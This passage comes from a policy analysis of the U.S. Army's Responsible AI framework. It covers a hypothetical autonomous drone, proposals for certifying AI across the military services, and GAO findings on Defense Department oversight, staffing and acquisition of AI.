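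If the drone hit an ambulance, investigators would want to know which images were used to train the model, which version was running and what the drone's camera captured. A summary card would fall short of the *traceable* principle because it would contain little beyond the model's intended use. Breaking Defense reported that the Army paid two companies up to $2 million in total for tools to make AI in Project Linchpin easier to trace and observe. But the framework, as publicly described, does not require the records investigators would need.

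Bang wanted commanders to decide how much risk to accept, which fits the *responsible* principle because it puts a particular person in charge. With this drone, the commander must make nearly all of that judgment before launch, when choosing where it may fly, for how long and what it may attack. To choose well, the commander would need to know how often the drone misidentifies things. As Swanson describes it, the framework helps the program manager choose defenses but does not cover what a commander must know.

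The *governable* principle is the hardest to satisfy, because jamming stops the operator from switching the drone off. Its designers would have to build limits into the drone itself, which could make it turn back after a set time, stay inside a set area and hold fire when target identification is uncertain. Swanson mentions no such limits and says the drone needs to continue in order to complete its mission.

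### Failing an objective or doing harm

Swanson's account of the drone fits her unusual definition of risk as "failing to achieve an objective". She wrote that some harm and injury "have to be tolerated". A drone that turned back because it was unsure of its target would count as a failure under her definition, even if it had avoided killing someone by mistake.

There is a good case for her view. Almost every military operation puts someone in danger, so a program manager who tried to remove all potential for injury could never field a weapon. Caution can also get soldiers killed, for example if a drone they are counting on aborts its mission whenever it meets jamming. The definition also works for software that is unlikely to injure anyone, such as a program that sends spare parts to the wrong depot.

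A drone that destroys an enemy tank has achieved its objective even if it also kills a family next to the tank. Under Swanson's definition, those deaths count as a risk only if protecting civilians was also an objective. It arguably always is, because the law of war binds the Army, but a manager filling in a self-assessment may be looking at a requirements document that mentions only range, speed and accuracy.

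Pfaff and colleagues give a better account of risk, in which lethal targeting has to balance defeating the enemy, avoiding civilian casualties and protecting one's own force. Lowering the risk to one of these raises it for the others. They think AI could lower all three risks by making attacks faster and more precise. A program could check this by tracking each risk separately. Under Swanson's definition, a drone could look safer because it hit more tanks, even if civilian deaths went up.

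Swanson does not use the definition consistently, since her description of Layer 1 mentions potential harm as well as the Army's objectives. The definition is adequate for deciding how much to spend on protecting a model from hackers, but the Army would need to make civilian safety an explicit objective before using the definition to judge whether a weapon was a responsible use of AI.

### What survived

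The framework was unfinished when Swanson wrote about it. That month, Christ (2024) said only, in *PEO Enterprise hot technology of 2025*, that the Army had "begun developing" it under a 500-day plan that started in August. The plan would have ended around the end of 2025, and the Army has not published a final version.

By summer 2025, Army AL&T Magazine (2025) listed Rocio Bauer as acting head of Swanson's office. The office then took on a wider mandate that includes systems engineering, according to LeBlanc's *Culture Eats Digital Engineering for Breakfast* (2026). Its late-2026 web page, the U.S. Army's *ASA(ALT) DES*, does not mention the Layered Defense Framework, but it describes a pilot that uses "risk-based measures" to protect systems from enemies, which may continue some of the same work. The page also still promotes the policy on software bills of materials.

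Project Linchpin, which was supposed to provide the lightest defenses, has lasted better. In October 2025, the general responsible for it said the Army would probably rename it and make it part of its next-generation network, but he did not expect the Army to give up the capability (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*).

The AI bill of materials has made more progress outside the Army than inside it. Discussion of the idea has sped up among security specialists, standards bodies and government agencies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). Congress said in a statement accompanying the fiscal year 2026 defense law that the Defense Department's software bill of materials policies should apply to AI where feasible.

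### Three services, three standards

Even if the office had finished the Army's framework, the other services would not have had to recognize its results. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Navy lieutenant Sean Courtney (2026) found that each service decides for itself how much evidence it needs before it trusts an AI system. The services can differ on which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample to test and which attacks to simulate. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy could require a completely new certification before using it on ship turbines.

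The Army has the same problem internally. It buys much of its AI through offices that each manage one type of equipment, so two offices may build similar tools that do not work together. A model approved to run on the Army's office network also needs a separate assessment for use in the field.

Courtney proposes three tiers for the whole department, which resemble the Army's layers but sort AI by what it does. Chatbots and other office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools for intelligence, logistics or maintenance would get a 15-day review that builds on another service's tests. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would need a full case, backed by test evidence, that they are trustworthy enough for a particular use. Swanson's drone would be in this last group regardless of how its program manager judged its value.

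Courtney would also bring back the AI bill of materials, with seven parts that include the model's known biases, the gaps in its training data and the results of simulated attacks. This would fix several of the problems that the drone example exposes. Companies would probably raise the same objections as they did to the Army's version, and Courtney accepts that his demands would create friction with some of them.

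He is more worried about the services, which he expects to resist giving up control over certification. He suggests a joint board with members from each service. If the board missed its own deadlines in its first 18 months, the Army and the other services would get their authority back.

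## What government auditors found

On October 14, 2026, GAO published a review of how the Defense Department was implementing Responsible AI. A Senate committee had requested the review in its 2024 report on the 2025 defense bill. Most of the findings concern the whole department, but they matter to the Army because it depends on the CDAO for guidance and tools.

### Ten AI projects

GAO surveyed ten of the department's components and asked each about one specific use of AI. The ten were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The uses ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents.

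The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and GAO's summaries of the cases were current through March 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the totals for each answer and GAO's warning that they cannot show how common any problem is across the department. Components had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher. The survey includes only one project from a service with dozens, and that project could be run much better or worse than the others.

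The press accounts do not identify the Army's use case or report its answers. The survey's totals are not findings about the Army.

### What the answers show

Four of the ten respondents told GAO that no requirements for their use case matched the Responsible AI tenets. This suggests a gap, because contractors generally build what the formal requirements specify. But it doesn't prove that the four systems violated the AI ethical principles. A program could keep good records and test its model thoroughly under ordinary software rules without connecting that work to a tenet. Some tenets also don't apply well to a single product. For example, the department's need to recruit more AI specialists wouldn't belong in the requirements for a targeting system.

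A match would not prove compliance either, because a requirement that a model be "traceable" could satisfy the survey question even if the contractor never handed over the records.

Seven respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Without monitoring, a program would struggle to meet the *reliable* principle, which requires testing for as long as a system is in service. The three who did not know may, for example, have worked on development and expected another office to run the finished system. But monitoring takes money, staff and a way to get data back from the field, and if the people answering for a project have not heard of a plan for it, there may not be one.

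Four respondents said their offices had not identified operational risks, and six said theirs had. The four offices may never have looked for risks. They may also have looked and found none, though that would be surprising, since even a simple AI tool can give wrong answers. The six offices that identified risks are probably in a better position than the four that did not.

The results on governance look better. EconoTimes reported that every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its use case, and that nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. A component might count among the nine with only a draft document that proposes a board, before anyone has been appointed to the board or reviewed a system. Only seven components had taken steps to establish oversight activities, so at least two of the nine had made some provision for an oversight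 body but not for the work of oversight.

All of these answers came from the components, which had an obvious interest in making their own projects look well run, so their admissions are more believable than their reassurances. The survey closed five months before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so it cannot show whether his push for speed changed how programs test or monitor their AI.

Two of the written responses describe problems the Army probably shares. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny. The Air Force said that companies did not disclose enough about the data, algorithms or other characteristics of their proprietary models. Much military targeting work is classified, and the Army had already scaled back its AI bill of materials after companies objected to sharing such information.

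### The council that stopped meeting

The Army and the department's other components are supposed to resolve shared problems through the Responsible AI Working Council. CDAO officials told GAO that the council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risks.

Officials from four components said they ran into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration", according to the report as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work under the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own AI governance system and found it hard to learn what other components were doing.

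The lapse came at a bad time for the Army, which was then developing its Layered Defense Framework. At council meetings, Army officials could have compared the framework's layers with the other services' plans and looked for a common standard of evidence. They could also have called their counterparts directly, and it is unclear whether they wanted the council's help. But without regular meetings, an officer working on this in one service may not know whom to call in another.

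The council is meeting again, but it still has no charter that sets out its members' responsibilities or how often it should meet. GAO thinks the council could lapse again, and recommended that the CDAO issue a charter. A charter would be easy to write, and a schedule would make it harder for the council to stop meeting without anyone objecting. But a charter would do less to address the cause of the lapse, which was that the people running the council had other work to do.

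### Staffing at the CDAO

A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three were filled as of February 2026, Oliverio reported. CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was being restructured.

Before the restructuring, the CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, according to GAO. The department then placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering. This may make it harder for the office to get a decision from the department's top leaders when a service ignores its guidance, but being closer to the department's researchers could help it develop better tests.

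The three employees belong to the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, which officials said builds trust in AI through testing, assessment and monitoring, and removes policy barriers. Other branches also contribute to the department's Responsible AI work. A policy branch runs "sandboxes", in which several agencies check AI use cases against existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. Another branch plans to collect lessons from across the department about which Responsible AI tools work.

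Even so, three people cannot give much help to a department with at least 378 AI use cases. The shortage could affect the Army's weapons as well as its office software. If the CDAO doesn't have the staff to help write the testable requirements that Directive 3000.09 calls for, Army testers will have to work out for themselves what a term like "traceable" means for a targeting system. The Army's own experts could make up for some of the shortage, if it has enough of them.

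GAO's second recommendation was that the CDAO address the division's workforce needs. The office could do this by hiring people, borrowing them from elsewhere or expecting less work from the division, but only the first two options would give the Army more help.

### The unfinished Pathway

In April 2026, almost four years after the department published the Pathway, 29 of its lines of effort (45 percent) were still incomplete. That count covers the whole department, and the press accounts do not include the number the Army is responsible for.

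It is also a crude measure of progress, because the lines of effort vary greatly in size. Naming a Responsible AI lead in each component takes far less work than creating the tools to apply the principles at every stage of an AI system's life. If the department did the easy tasks first, more than 45 percent of the work could remain. But some of the 29 may be nearly done.

Which work is unfinished matters more to the Army than the percentage. Without a finished guide to testing, for instance, every Army program would have to invent its own method, while an unfinished plan for cooperation with allies would make little difference to most programs. Congress would learn much more from a list of the 29, with the office responsible for each, than from the total.

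### How the department has responded

The department agreed with both recommendations in an email. GAO lists both as open, meaning it has not yet confirmed that the department carried them out, and there is no completion date, EconoTimes reported.

The Defense Department has not always acted quickly on recommendations it agreed with. In March 2022 GAO made seven recommendations about the department's AI strategies, its inventory of AI projects and how its components work together. The department agreed with all seven and has carried out six, mostly by issuing strategies, guidance and roadmaps. The one still open is to define the roles and responsibilities of the military services and other organizations when they collaborate on AI.

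Officials said in September 2024 that they would first publish a charter for the CDAO and then a directive setting out who does what. The charter came out that November. The directive had not appeared by August 2025, when the department moved the CDAO and ordered a rewrite of the charter. In August 2026, officials estimated they would finish both documents by April 2027, five years after GAO made the recommendation.

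This leaves basic questions unsettled for the Army. For example, if the Army and the Air Force buy the same model, the directive might specify which service should lead the testing. The services can reach such agreements on their own, but negotiating each one takes time.

In the October 2026 report, GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce. GAO seems to have lost some patience with the department. Congress could set a deadline in law, which GAO has no power to do.

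### Who works on AI

The workforce recommendations date from December 2023, when GAO found that the department could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The department had defined AI "work roles" (sets of tasks that require particular knowledge and abilities), but it had not entered them in its personnel systems, created a qualification program for them or made anyone responsible for doing so.

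If the Army doesn't know how many people it has to test its AI, it can't tell whether it has enough. A program manager who needs someone to examine a contractor's model may also have no easy way to find a qualified person in another command.

GAO recommended that the CDAO assign responsibility for the remaining steps and set a timeline, and that the department align its personnel plan with its other strategies. The department partly agreed at first, then sent a more detailed plan in August 2024. Under that plan, each service, including the Army, would appoint a manager to oversee workforce planning for civilians in data and AI jobs. The department expected to code the new work roles by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027, but said it needed more money to carry out the timeline in full.

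As of September 2025, the department had given GAO no further updates. GAO still listed the first two recommendations as open. It listed the third as partly addressed because the personnel plan had improved but still used terms such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent" for groups that include AI workers. It is unclear whether the department met the September 2026 target.

The Army's new career path for AI officers should make those officers easy to count, but it will not help the Army identify the civilian engineers who test models or the contracting officers who have to decide whether companies' claims about their AI are plausible.

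### Buying AI

GAO also found in 2023 that the department had no guidance on acquiring AI tools and no concrete plans or timeline for producing any, according to Airforce Technology. The services lacked such guidance too, and GAO addressed one of its recommendations to the Army. It is unclear whether the Army has since carried it out. Even a finished Layered Defense Framework would have filled only part of the gap in guidance.

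GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases in depth at four federal agencies. Four of the purchases were from the Defense Department, and the auditors picked those from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. As with the later survey, they warned that the sample was too small and too selective to generalize from.

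Officials across the agencies said they had trouble getting data scientists and other experts to evaluate companies' proposals and found it hard to understand what AI would cost. GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from buying AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office had told agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository. Defense Department officials said they were not prepared to do this because the department's policies did not require anyone to collect the lessons.

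Suppose an Army office buys a model that recognizes vehicles and later discovers that the contract gives it no right to inspect the training data. If nobody records the problem, the next office to buy a similar model may sign a contract with the same gap and end up with a model that is just as hard to audit under the *traceable* principle.

GAO recommended that the Defense Department require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, and the department agreed. The recommendation is addressed to the whole department, so it is not evidence that any particular Army purchase went badly. Some lessons, particularly those about weapons, will be too sensitive for a government-wide repository, but the Army could still share them with the other services on a classified network.
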